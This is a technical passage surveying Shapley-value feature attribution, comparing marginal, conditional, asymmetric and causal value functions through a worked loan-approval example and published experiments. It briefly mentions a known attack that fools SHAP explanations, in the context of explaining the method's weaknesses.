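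In defending the Shapley axioms, Aas and colleagues remark that it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero attribution to a feature with no influence on the prediction. If influence means what the program does with the feature, this remark is in some tension with their own value function, which gives a nonzero attribution to an unused feature whenever it is correlated with one the program uses.

Their objection to the marginal version is more persuasive. The marginal version mixes values from different cases, and a model's outputs may be erratic on combinations far from its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs X1, X2 and an engineered third input X3 = X1 × X2. To find the worth of X1 and X2 together, the marginal value function fixes them and draws X3 from other cases, so almost every input it builds violates the equation that defines X3.

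This weakness also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack published in 2020 by other researchers, who built models that discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP's standard algorithm creates. SHAP's explanations then made the models look fair.

In the loan example, all four combinations of degree and job occur, so the marginal value function uses only combinations found among real applicants. When one feature is an exact copy of the other, the function uses impossible combinations half the time, which strongly affects interactions. The four models below give the same output in every case that can occur, because the two features are always equal. The numbers are for a case in which both features equal 1.

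| Model | Original's marginal attribution | Copy's marginal attribution | Pair's marginal dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1 × x2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The conditional value function gives each feature 1/4 in all four models, with a dividend of −1/2. The marginal value function shows synergy in the product and none in the others, and this difference comes entirely from what the models would do if the original and the copy had different values. The models really do differ in this way, but the difference may be an accident of training, because all four fit the data equally well when the two features always match.

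Conditioning also has practical problems. It needs a distribution for the missing features given every possible set of known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst simply uses matching cases from the training data, all features can get equal shares, however the model uses them. This happens when each of a person's measurements is unique to that person, as precise measurements often are. Knowing any one of them leaves only that person's own record, and the first feature added always gets all the credit, so the equal shares reflect only the precision of the measurements. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data is enough to make the values unique and produce this result.

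Smoothing and statistical modelling can avoid that failure, but the analyst has to choose how to smooth or model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two software packages for conditional Shapley importance still don't supply confidence intervals with proven coverage. The marginal version is much easier to compute, and a simpler variant of it may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave their highest clarity rating to the variant that draws every missing feature independently, even though it produces more impossible inputs than the usual marginal version.

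### Experiments that assume the answer

Both sides report success in tests of their methods. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. They ran simulations with three and ten features. They also repeatedly picked four measurements at random from smartphone sensor data and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal version came closer to the true contributions.

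Aas and colleagues simulated dependent features with linear and more complicated models. In a linear model with three normally distributed features, SHAP's standard marginal algorithm did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They then explained a model of mortgage default with 28 variables, where they had no true values to compare with.

These results don't conflict, because the two groups compared their results with different quantities. Janzing and colleagues used what they call the true contributions, which for a linear model are exactly the marginal Shapley values. Aas and colleagues used the conditional Shapley values. Each group showed that its method computes the quantity it had already decided was correct.

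In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and three colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, tried to compare the methods by usefulness. They used data from a peer-to-peer lender to train a model that predicts defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, each with its average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

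That test also favours the marginal value function, because both change one input while leaving the others alone. It shows which fields to edit to change the program's output. But applicants have to change their actual circumstances, and a better job might also change their income, savings and debts. Kumar and colleagues add that Shapley values don't correspond to particular actions anyway. A Shapley value averages many marginal contributions, and the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay as they are is only one of them.

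In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the conditional version did better. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted their model with the lasso, a method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

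This is a good reason to spread credit when choosing genes for further tests, but it isn't evidence that conditioning identifies causes. A gene that does nothing also gets credit if it is correlated with one that matters. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and explaining it with the marginal version. Training that model took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

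"True to the Model or True to the Data?" advises analysts to be true to the model in some applications and true to the data in others, and both of its experiments support this. But the data here are a joint distribution, which is the same whichever way the causal arrow between two features points, so an attribution can be true to the data without reflecting which feature causes the other.

### Two records of the same job

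Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" because marginal attributions depend on impossible inputs, while conditional ones depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the bank's data also contain a tax record of the applicant's job. This record always agrees with the job field, and the bank's rule ignores it. Under the marginal value function, the tax record gets zero and the degree and the job keep their 5/16.

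Under the conditional value function, the degree falls to 7/24 and the two job records get 1/6 each. Together the job records now have 1/3, more than the degree, although the applicant and the bank's decision are unchanged and the analyst has only counted the same fact twice. This strengthens the argument against equal shares for copies, since double counting would not raise the job's total in the same way under a rule that gave the tax record nothing.

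Kumar and colleagues consider Frye and colleagues' proposed remedy of adding causes before their effects. They state that if the second record is known to be a copy of the first, the other features keep the attributions they had without the copy. This isn't quite right if the analyst knows only that the job comes before its copy and averages equally over the three orders that respect this. The copy gets zero and the job gets 1/3, but the degree stays at 7/24 instead of returning to 5/16. Kumar and colleagues' broader complaint is that such attributions depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

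### What each side is explaining

In a July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey treat the two sides of the dispute as answering different questions. The marginal value function shows how the output would change if someone set an input to another value, while the conditional one shows how the expected output changes when someone learns a feature's value. Both answers can be correct, and a study should report which one it gives. Sarpong and Commey treat causal effects in the world as a separate subject from feature attribution.

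Many people who ask for an explanation are interested in that separate subject. *cc-Shapley* (2026) includes it by adding the model's output to the causal graph of the real features, with an arrow from each feature the model was trained on. In such a graph, a degree can affect the loan decision both directly and by helping the applicant get a job. Janzing and colleagues also include the real features in their graph, but they intervene further downstream, on the program's inputs. Frye and colleagues accept that ordinary Shapley values may be enough to explain the program, but say they aim to explain the model in light of the causes behind the data.

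Whether equal division is a mistake depends on what the attribution is supposed to explain. If it is supposed to explain the program, the causal objection fails, because one input doesn't produce another unless the software computes it, and how the real features came about is irrelevant. Equal division may still be unsatisfying for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues point out that when a model multiplies independent features with averages of zero, each feature gets the same share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the others. This complaint isn't about causes, since the features in their example are independent.

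The causal objection also fails if the attribution is supposed to explain what an observer learns. Observing either end of a causal arrow gives information about the other. In the loan example, a degree and a well-paid job are equally good evidence of each other, and an observer who learns either one revises the expected output by the same amount. On this reading, even a perfect copy of a feature should get half the credit, because an observer can predict the output equally well from the copy alone or the original alone.

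The objection succeeds if the attribution is supposed to trace a result to its origins in the world. All the information in the copied video came from the original, so giving the copy half the credit is an error. But if the model reads only the copy, an intervention that edits the copy would change the output even though the original stayed the same. A causal explanation therefore has to specify whether it identifies the source of a value or the effect of changing it.

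For the loan applicant, the objection supports a more limited conclusion. If degrees lead to well-paid jobs, there is a case for giving the degree some of the job's credit, and if jobs lead to degrees, there is a case for the reverse. Attributions that stay at 5/16 in both cases don't reflect this difference. But the bank also requires the two together, whichever came first, and knowing that one feature helped cause the other doesn't by itself determine how to divide the credit for that joint requirement.

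## Who gets the interaction when causes are placed before their effects?

A Shapley attribution can incorporate causal knowledge by restricting the orders in which features arrive. If degrees lead to jobs, the attribution averages only over orders in which the degree arrives before the job. Frye and colleagues call the results asymmetric Shapley values. The earlier examples of the copied feature and the two coins suggested that this restriction gives more credit to the cause when the features overlap, and to the effect when the model needs both.

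### Choosing the orders

The ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight. An asymmetric Shapley value lets the analyst choose a weight w(π) for each order π, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1:

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ], summed over all orders π,

where P is the group of features that arrive before i in the order π.

Three of the four Shapley axioms still hold when causes are placed before their effects. Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their weighted average does too. Linearity also holds in each order and therefore in the average, and a feature that adds nothing to any group still gets nothing. Symmetry fails unless the weights happen to restore it.

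Some rules that are not weighted averages over orders also satisfy these three axioms, although Frye and colleagues state that none do. With three players, suppose a rule gives the dividend of {1, 2} to player 1, that of {2, 3} to player 2 and that of {1, 3} to player 3, and splits the trio's dividend equally. The rule meets all three axioms, but no weighting of orders produces it, because player 1 would always have to arrive after 2, player 2 after 3, and player 3 after 1. Excluding such rules requires a further condition, monotonicity, under which nobody's payment is negative if no arrival ever lowers a group's worth. *Characterizations of the Random Order Values by Harsanyi Payoff Vectors* (Derks, Laan and Vasil’ev, 2006) treats averages over orders as one family among many ways to distribute dividends among a coalition's members.

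Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use a causal graph, which they call distal and proximate. The distal approach allows only orders in which every known ancestor precedes its descendants, and weights those orders equally. The proximate approach puts descendants first. Neither needs a complete graph. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can impose that one constraint and leave the rest of the order unconstrained. With no causal knowledge, the result is the ordinary Shapley values. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function in both approaches because they think an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can add causal knowledge.

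### The last to arrive still collects

Weighting the orders doesn't change the rule that the last member of a set to arrive collects its dividend, so

φ(i) = Σ p(i, S) × d(S), summed over all S that contain i,

where p(i, S) is the total weight of the orders in which i is the last member of S to arrive. With equal weights p(i, S) is 1/|S|, the equal division of the ordinary Shapley value.

If ancestors always come before their descendants, a feature can't be the last member of any set that also contains one of its descendants, so it gets no part of that set's dividend. For a cause and its effect, the effect gets the pair's entire dividend, whether positive or negative. If descendants come first, the cause gets it.

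Game theorists reached the same rule from a different starting point. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, review a 1992 proposal by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern for organisations in which people can join a coalition only after all their subordinates. Faigle and Kern divide each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to the number of permitted orders in which each comes last among them. Because subordinates join first, the boss receives the whole dividend that boss and subordinate produce together.

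Under this rule, a player who contributes nothing can change how the others share their earnings, an effect Algaba and van den Brink also discuss. Suppose two players earn 1 together and nothing apart, and either may come first. Each gets 1/2. Now add a third player who contributes nothing and may enter only after player 1. The permitted orders are 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. Player 2 comes after player 1 in two of the three, and so gets 2/3. Algaba and van den Brink describe a modified rule whose allocations don't depend on such irrelevant players. In the loan example, the tax record that duplicated the job field had this effect. Because the tax record had to follow the job, the degree came after the job in two of the three orders and was assigned two thirds of the pair's negative dividend, which kept the degree's attribution at 7/24.

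### Counting orders

With more features, the analyst has to work out how often each one comes last. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, give an example with gene activity G, disease stage D and another variable C, such as age. Genes affect the disease stage, so G must precede D, while C can go anywhere. The three permitted orders are GDC, GCD and CGD. The stage arrives after the genes alone in one order and after both other features in two, so its attribution is

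1/3 × [ v(GD) − v(G) ] + 2/3 × [ v(GDC) − v(GC) ].

The stage also gets the whole dividend of the genes and the stage, and two thirds of the dividend of all three features. C gets the remaining third.

A feature's contribution depends on which features come before it, but not on their order, so one calculation covers all the orders in which it has the same predecessors. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, use this to compute asymmetric values quickly when the causal graph is a tree. They tested a standard network called Child, after removing some of its arrows. The resulting graph permits 741 billion orders, but an average feature has only about 2,000 distinct groups of predecessors. Their program found all the groups in less than a second.

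Placing causes first can also make an intractable computation tractable. Companeetz and colleagues consider Naive Bayes data, in which one feature is the parent of all the others, and the others are independent once the parent's value is known. For such data, ordinary Shapley values with the conditional value function are #P-hard to compute, even for a model that uses only one feature. This means that no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. With causes first, the parent starts every order, and fixing its value makes the remaining features independent. Companeetz and colleagues prove that the asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time in this setting exactly when ordinary Shapley values can be for independent features, as is the case for decision trees.

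For less regular graphs, Companeetz and colleagues sample permitted orders at random. In the Child network, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors on attributions close to zero. Large, densely connected graphs are still difficult because both the number of groups and the computation needed for each conditional expectation can grow quickly. Companeetz and colleagues take the causal graph from the network that describes the data. They note that this makes sense only if the network's arrows represent causes, and a network can fit the data even if its arrows don't.

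### What the loan applicant's degree gains

If degrees lead to jobs, only one order remains, with the degree first. Under the conditional value function,

- degree: v(A) − v(∅) = 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8
- job: v(AB) − v(A) = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4

Equal division gave each feature 5/16. The degree now gets 1/16 more because the pair's dividend is −1/8 and all of it, instead of half, is assigned to the job. If jobs led to degrees, the two attributions would swap. If neither caused the other, both orders would count and each feature would get 5/16 again.

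The causal value function gives the same 3/8 and 1/4. It differs from the conditional one only in v(B), the worth of the job alone, which doesn't enter the calculation in this order. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that, with causes first, the conditional and causal value functions give the same attributions as long as no hidden common cause links features that the analyst has left unordered.

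Asymmetric values also handle a case that neither earlier value function could. Suppose again that the bank ignores degrees and approves everyone with a well-paid job, so there is 1/2 to explain. If degrees lead to jobs, the degree gets 1/4, because having one raises the chance of a well-paid job from 1/2 to 3/4, and the job gets the other 1/4. If jobs lead to degrees, the job gets the full 1/2 and the degree correctly gets nothing.

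When the bank requires both a degree and a well-paid job, the attributions depend on how strongly the two features overlap. The table shows the attributions for an applicant with both, for different shares of graduates who have a well-paid job. In every case, half of all applicants have a degree and half have a well-paid job.

| Graduates with a well-paid job | Pair's dividend | Equal division, each feature | Degree first: degree | Degree first: job |
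|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | −1/8 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, every graduate has a well-paid job, so the job adds nothing to the degree and gets no credit. This is the same situation as the copied video, and the method gives the answer the critics wanted. In the top row, a degree makes no difference to anyone's job. The bank still treats the two alike, yet the degree gets only half as much credit as the job. The only reason is that the method counts the degree first, when it can't yet secure a loan, and the job second, when it can.

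In the original example, the degree gets more credit than the job only because the overlap slightly outweighs the synergy. With the marginal value function, which leaves the overlap out of v(A), the same order would give the degree 1/8 and the job 1/2. Van de Wiel and colleagues say that the order makes no difference to marginal attributions. That holds for the linear model in their illustration, but not for a model that multiplies its inputs.

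### Features that overlap

Where overlap dominates, placing causes first can reveal something that equal division hides. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, marital status and working hours, and weighted all 967,680 such orders equally. Each attribution measured how much a feature raised the model's probability for the person's true income group, and they averaged these attributions over many people.

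Sex had a fairly small attribution under equal division but the largest when the four causes came first. Frye and colleagues conclude that sex predicts much of the variation in marital status, occupation and working hours, and through them income. On their measure, sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This is large compared with the model's improvement over always guessing the more common income group, since the model was right about 85% of the time and that guess would be right 76% of the time.

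Moving a feature to the front can lower its attribution below what equal division gives, although Frye and colleagues say it can't. In the top row of the loan table, the degree's attribution falls from 3/8 to 1/4, and on their own measure, averaged over all applicants, it falls from 3/16 to 1/8. In the census data, the gain for sex suggests that overlap outweighed synergy, but the experiment had no independent measure of what sex contributes, so it can't show that the new attributions are more accurate.

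Another of their experiments shows how strongly the order can determine the result. They trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, and added the steps in chronological order. Attributions fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. Each recording is an arbitrary slice of a longer signal, so the early steps aren't inherently more informative than the late ones. The early steps get the credit because the later ones mostly repeat the same information.

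When only one order remains, the first k attributions add up to what the first k features achieve without the rest. Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate model on each initial stretch of the recordings, and the models' accuracy closely followed the running total of the attributions. Someone deciding how much of a signal to record could use that total directly.

In the gene example, Van de Wiel and colleagues put causes first for a practical reason. Adding gene activity to a clinical model often improves its predictions very little, which can make genes look unimportant. But if genes influence how far a tumour has spread, the tumour stage already contains much of the information a doctor could get from the genes.

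They studied 845 people with colorectal cancer, training on 676 and testing on 169. Their best model, a type of random forest, predicted how long patients would live without a relapse. They measured its accuracy with the C-index, roughly the chance that a model ranks two patients in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754. A model trained without the genes scored 0.731, only 0.023 lower. The table shows how the Shapley values divide the 0.254 by which the full model beats guessing.

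| Feature | All orders | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Sex, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes matter far more than the leave-one-out comparison suggests, and most of that difference appears even when the interaction is divided equally. Placing the genes before the stage adds another 0.043 to their attribution. Attributions in two other models shifted in the same direction.

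Suppose a linear model predicts β₁G + β₂D from genes G and stage D, where D = γG + noise and all averages are zero. If the genes are placed first, they get (β₁ + β₂γ)G, which is their direct effect plus their effect through the stage. The stage gets β₂(D − γG), the effect of the part of the stage that the genes don't explain. The genes' share matches the total effect that epidemiologists calculate in a mediation analysis. If there were synergy between genes and stage, the two would no longer match, because the stage would get all of the synergy. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading even asymmetric values as causal without further assumptions.

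Putting upstream features first can also mislead when the outcome causes the features. *cc-Shapley* compares two cases, one where a feature X affects the outcome through an intermediate M and one where the outcome affects X through M. In the first case, X precedes M and gets credit for all of the effect that passes through M. In the second, M precedes X. Suppose the outcome is a disease that causes inflammation, which in turn causes a fever. The fever adds nothing to the diagnosis once a doctor knows about the inflammation, so it gets zero credit. *cc-Shapley* objects that an intermediate step removes X's credit only when the effect runs from the outcome to X.

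### Features that need each other

Kelen and colleagues examined asymmetric values as a tool for finding root causes, for example when a phone network slows down. They measured how much of the variance in the outcome each feature explains when it is added. They used variance because, for a regression model, each feature's attributions average to zero over the data, as some cases lie above the average and others below it.

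Their simplest example is an outcome equal to X₁ × X₂, where both features are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Knowing X₁ alone doesn't help predict the product, so if X₁ comes first, X₂ gets all the credit, even though the two features play identical roles.

In a second example, the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², which has a variance of 128. Multiplying out the square gives 4X₁² + 8X₁X₂ + 4X₂². The squared terms each have a variance of 32, and the cross term has a variance of 64. If X₁ comes first, it gets 32, and X₂ gets 96, which is its own 32 plus the 64 from the cross term. Dividing the cross term equally would give each feature 64.

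These features are independent, so no arrow connects them. Kelen and colleagues add a case where X₁ does cause X₂, with X₂ = X₁ + 2Y for an independent noise variable Y and an outcome of (X₁ + X₂)². This equals (2X₁ + 2Y)², so X₁ again gets 32 and X₂ gets 96. They call this result incorrect, but placing X₁ first raises its share. X₂ contains both X₁ and the noise, so it explains about 104 of the 128 by itself. Added to X₁'s 32, that exceeds the total, so the pair's dividend is slightly negative, and dividing it equally would give X₁ only about 28. The independent examples are therefore better evidence against the method.

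Synergy of this kind also appears in real data. Kelen and colleagues predicted the violent crime rate in 2,215 American communities from 124 features. Two of these, the share of people aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who had never married, have a correlation of 0.79. Two features that overlap so much should explain less together than the sum of what each explains alone.

| Variance explained | Flexible model | Additive model |
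|---|---|---|
| Age share alone | 7.58% | 7.58% |
| Never-married share alone | 9.22% | 9.22% |
| Both together | 22.70% | 10.83% |

The flexible model gave the opposite result. If age is placed first, as a cause of marriage rates would be, age gets 7.58 points and the never-married share gets 15.12, well above the 9.22 that the share explains alone. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 220 communities. But among all 7,626 pairs of features in these data, Kelen and colleagues found many that explained more together than separately.

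The same rule can be useful with the order reversed. Frye and colleagues propose a test for discrimination in university admissions that places the applicant's choice of department before gender, although gender affects that choice. Gender's attribution then measures what gender adds once the department is known. In simulated data where gender mattered only through the choice of department, its attribution was approximately zero. When hidden referrals also favoured men, it was positive. Because gender comes after the department, it also gets the whole interaction between them. That seems right for an auditor, since a university that favours men in only one department is still discriminating by gender, but it exaggerates gender's importance for someone who wants to compare it with the department's.

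### Keeping only additive models

Kelen and colleagues' remedy is to use asymmetric values with a generalized additive model, which predicts the outcome by adding up a separate function of each feature. Such a model can't multiply two features, so it has no synergy to divide between them.

They prove two results about the best additive model. If two features are independent, the variance they explain together is the sum of what each explains alone, so the order makes no difference. In the example with the squared sum, each feature gets 32, and the 64 from the cross term belongs to neither. If the features are dependent, their interaction can't exceed −2 times the covariance between their parts of the prediction. If those parts rise and fall together, the interaction is negative, and whichever feature comes first gets more than it would if it came second.

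In the crime data, the additive model explains 10.83% with both features. When age is placed first, the never-married share gets 3.25 percentage points, as one would expect from two overlapping features.

The second result does not cover parts that move in opposite directions. Kelen and colleagues give an example with two independent normal variables, A and B, each with a variance of 1. The features are X₁ = 0.1A + B and X₂ = 0.1A − B, and the outcome is A. Each feature alone explains only about 1% of the outcome's variance, because most of the feature's own variation comes from B. Adding the two features cancels B, so 5X₁ + 5X₂ predicts the outcome perfectly. The feature added second therefore gets 99% of the credit, even though the model is linear. They consider this case unnatural and found nothing like it in their data.

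Giving up interactions can make predictions considerably worse. On hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83% of the variance unexplained, compared with 63% for the unrestricted model. On the critical temperatures of superconductors, it left 18% compared with 10%. The gap was smaller for crime, at 41% compared with 38%. Grouping related features narrows the gap, because the model can then combine features freely within a group. With 13 groups, the crime model left 39% unexplained. With ten groups, Kelen and colleagues' model of mobile-phone data left 47% of the variance in download speeds unexplained, compared with 44% without restrictions.

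The remedy also changes what the attribution explains. An engineer who needs to know why a network is slow can choose an additive model from the start, but the bank already has a rule, which an additive model can only approximate. The best additive approximation gives a score of 7/8 to an applicant with both a degree and a job, 3/8 to an applicant with only one of them, and −1/8 to an applicant with neither. Of the rule's total variance of 15/64, the degree explains 9/64 and the job adds 3/64. The approximation doesn't account for the remaining 3/64, which comes from the requirement that the applicant have both. These numbers are sensible for the approximation, but the bank doesn't use it to make its decisions.

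### An arrow that does nothing

Heskes and colleagues found another problem with synergy, using the exclusive-or model (1 when two features differ, 0 when they match) with all four combinations equally common. Knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected output. When the features differ, the output is 1/2 above its average, and Shapley values that assume nothing about causes give each feature 1/4.

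Now suppose the analyst draws an arrow from the first feature to the second but gives it zero strength, so the first has no effect on the second. The data and the model stay the same, but the first feature must now come before the second in every ordering, so the attributions change from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. The same thing happens in the top row of the loan table, where adding an arrow of zero strength changes the attributions for the degree and the job from 3/8 each to 1/4 and 1/2.

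A very weak arrow has almost the same effect as an arrow of zero strength, so the problem isn't limited to graphs with a mistaken arrow. Heskes and colleagues varied the strength of the arrow and trained neural networks on 100 cases at a time, repeating each setting 100 times. The gap between the two asymmetric attributions jumped as soon as the analyst assumed an arrow, however weak. In this model the first feature gets nothing at any strength, because knowing its value doesn't help predict whether the second will match it.

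The jump comes entirely from synergy. In an additive model, the only interaction is overlap, which shrinks to zero as the arrow weakens, so a doubtful arrow hardly affects the attributions. When a model combines its features non-additively, a doubtful arrow can move half of the interaction from one feature to the other. More data won't reduce that amount, although it may help the analyst decide whether the arrow exists. Heskes and colleagues avoid the jump by keeping all the orders and using the graph to change the value function instead.

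## Does simulating interventions divide the interaction correctly?

Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values combine the causal value function with the ordinary Shapley formula, which weights all feature orders equally. They therefore still satisfy all four Shapley axioms and split each pair's dividend equally between its two features. The interventions only change the value of each feature alone, and so the size of the dividend.

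### The loan example with interventions

If degrees lead to jobs, the causal worths are 3/4 for the degree and 1/2 for the job, so the dividends are

- degree: 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8
- job: 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8
- degree and job together: 1 − 3/4 − 1/2 + 3/8 = 1/8

Adding half of the last dividend to each feature gives the degree 7/16 and the job 3/16. If jobs led to degrees, the two attributions would swap.

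The pair's dividend is 1/8 under the causal value function, halfway between 3/8 under the marginal one and −1/8 under the conditional one. Fixing the degree raises the chance of a well-paid job by 1/4. The causal and conditional versions both count this 1/4 as part of the degree's effect alone, which lowers the pair's dividend by the same amount. The conditional version lowers it by another 1/4 because a well-paid job is evidence of a degree, but the causal version doesn't, because the job didn't cause the degree.

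The method that puts causes first gave the degree 3/8, so causal Shapley values give this cause 1/16 more credit. That 1/16 is the degree's half of the pair's dividend. Putting causes first gives the whole dividend to the job. The next table compares the two methods for the same shares of graduates with well-paid jobs as before.

| Graduates with a well-paid job | Pair's causal dividend | Causal: degree | Causal: job | Degree first: degree | Degree first: job |
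|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/8 | 7/16 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the top row, the degree has no effect on anyone's job, and both features get 3/8, as they would without an arrow. Simulating interventions therefore avoids the jump that an arrow of zero strength produces when causes must come first. In the bottom row, the degree fully determines the job, and the job gets nothing.

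That zero depends on the bank checking both features. Suppose instead that it checks only the job, and that all graduates and no one else have well-paid jobs. Setting either feature to 1 then guarantees approval, so the two features split the 1/2 to be explained equally. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) reports the same result for a chain in which X affects M and the outcome depends only on M. Both features get 0.25, as they do without any causal knowledge. This split would still not satisfy the critics who wanted a copied video to get no credit.

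In principle, an experimenter could assign degrees and jobs at random and measure all four worths. The experiment would show that 1/8 of the applicant's result appears only when she has both. It wouldn't show how much of that 1/8 belongs to the degree, because the even split comes from averaging over orders, not from the measurements.

### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can change a prediction because the model reads it, or because it affects other features that the model reads. Heskes and colleagues separate these two effects within each marginal contribution. Let P be the features already fixed, i the next to arrive, and R the rest. Going from v(P) to v(P ∪ {i}) changes both the model's input for i and the distribution of R. They make these changes one at a time, using an intermediate quantity

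m = E[ f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(X_P = x_P) ].

Here the model reads the actual value of i, but the features in R keep the distribution they had before anyone fixed i. The contribution then splits into

v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) = [ m − v(P) ] + [ v(P ∪ {i}) − m ],

where the first bracket is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. Averaging each over all orders splits the whole attribution.

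| Arrival | v(P) | m | v(P ∪ {i}) | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Job second | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Job first | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Degree second | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The degree's 7/16 therefore consists of a direct 5/16 and an indirect 1/8, while the job's 3/16 is all direct. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects, and they gave each feature 5/16. The causal version moves 1/8 from the job to the degree for the degree's influence on the job. That influence contributes 1/4 when the degree arrives first and nothing when the job is already fixed, so the average over the two orders is 1/8.

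The synergy appears in the direct effects. The degree's direct effect is 1/8 when it is added first and 1/2 when it is added second, and the difference, 3/8, is the marginal dividend. Because the bank multiplies its inputs, changing the distribution of R before changing the model's input would give a different split between direct and indirect effects. The natural direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis have the same problem.

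### Four graphs with the same data

To compare the methods, Heskes and colleagues use a linear model that ignores one of its two features, f = βx2. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of X2 given x1 is αx1. Four causal relationships can produce these data: X1 affects X2, X2 affects X1, a hidden common cause affects both, or each affects the other. The last has a cycle, so it isn't a causal graph in the usual sense. They treat it as a process that has reached equilibrium, in which setting one feature shifts the other as much as observing it would.

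Every method tested gives one of three answers. "Direct only" gives X1 nothing and X2 the whole βx2. "Evenly split" gives X1 half of its indirect effect, αβx1/2, and X2 the rest. "Root cause" gives X1 its full indirect effect, αβx1, and X2 the rest.

| Method | X1 → X2 | X2 → X1 | Common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
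| Conditional | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Conditional, causes first | Root cause | Direct only | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Causal | Evenly split | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |
| Causal, causes first | Root cause | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |

When a common cause links the features, conditioning with causes first wrongly credits X1 with influencing X2, although an intervention on X1 would leave X2 unchanged. Both causal methods avoid this error. But ordinary causal Shapley values are identical for the first and last graphs. The model doesn't use X1, so an arrow from X2 back to X1 can't affect the output.

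The bank's rule reads both features, so more of the graphs get different answers under causal Shapley values:

| Relationship | v(A) | v(B) | Pair's dividend | Degree | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees lead to jobs | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 7/16 | 3/16 |
| Jobs lead to degrees | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 7/16 |
| Common cause | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Each affects the other | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

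The last two rows have the same attributions despite very different dividends, but the attributions split differently into direct and indirect effects. With a common cause, each feature's 5/16 is all direct, while with mutual influence 3/16 is direct and 1/8 is indirect. The common-cause row also matches the marginal result, and the mutual-influence row matches the conditional one. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal Shapley values always equal the marginal ones if hidden common causes account for all the dependence between features, and the conditional ones if mutual influence does.

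When X1 affects X2, either "evenly split" or "root cause" can be used, and Heskes and colleagues say the choice depends on the context. They cite two theories of human judgement. One holds that people judge causes by imagining several possible sequences of events, which resembles averaging over orders. The other holds that people mostly credit the root cause when events follow one another in time. The linear model contains only overlap, so the comparison can't show which method handles synergy better.

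### Season and temperature

Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a model built from many decision trees to predict daily rentals from a time trend, two variables for the season, and four for the weather. They treated the trend and the season as possible causes of the weather, and they assumed that the features were normally distributed when simulating interventions.

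October 10 and December 3, 2012, were both about 13 °C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values were nearly the same for both days and gave credit mostly to temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both temperature and season and differed between the two days, which Heskes and colleagues consider the most sensible result.

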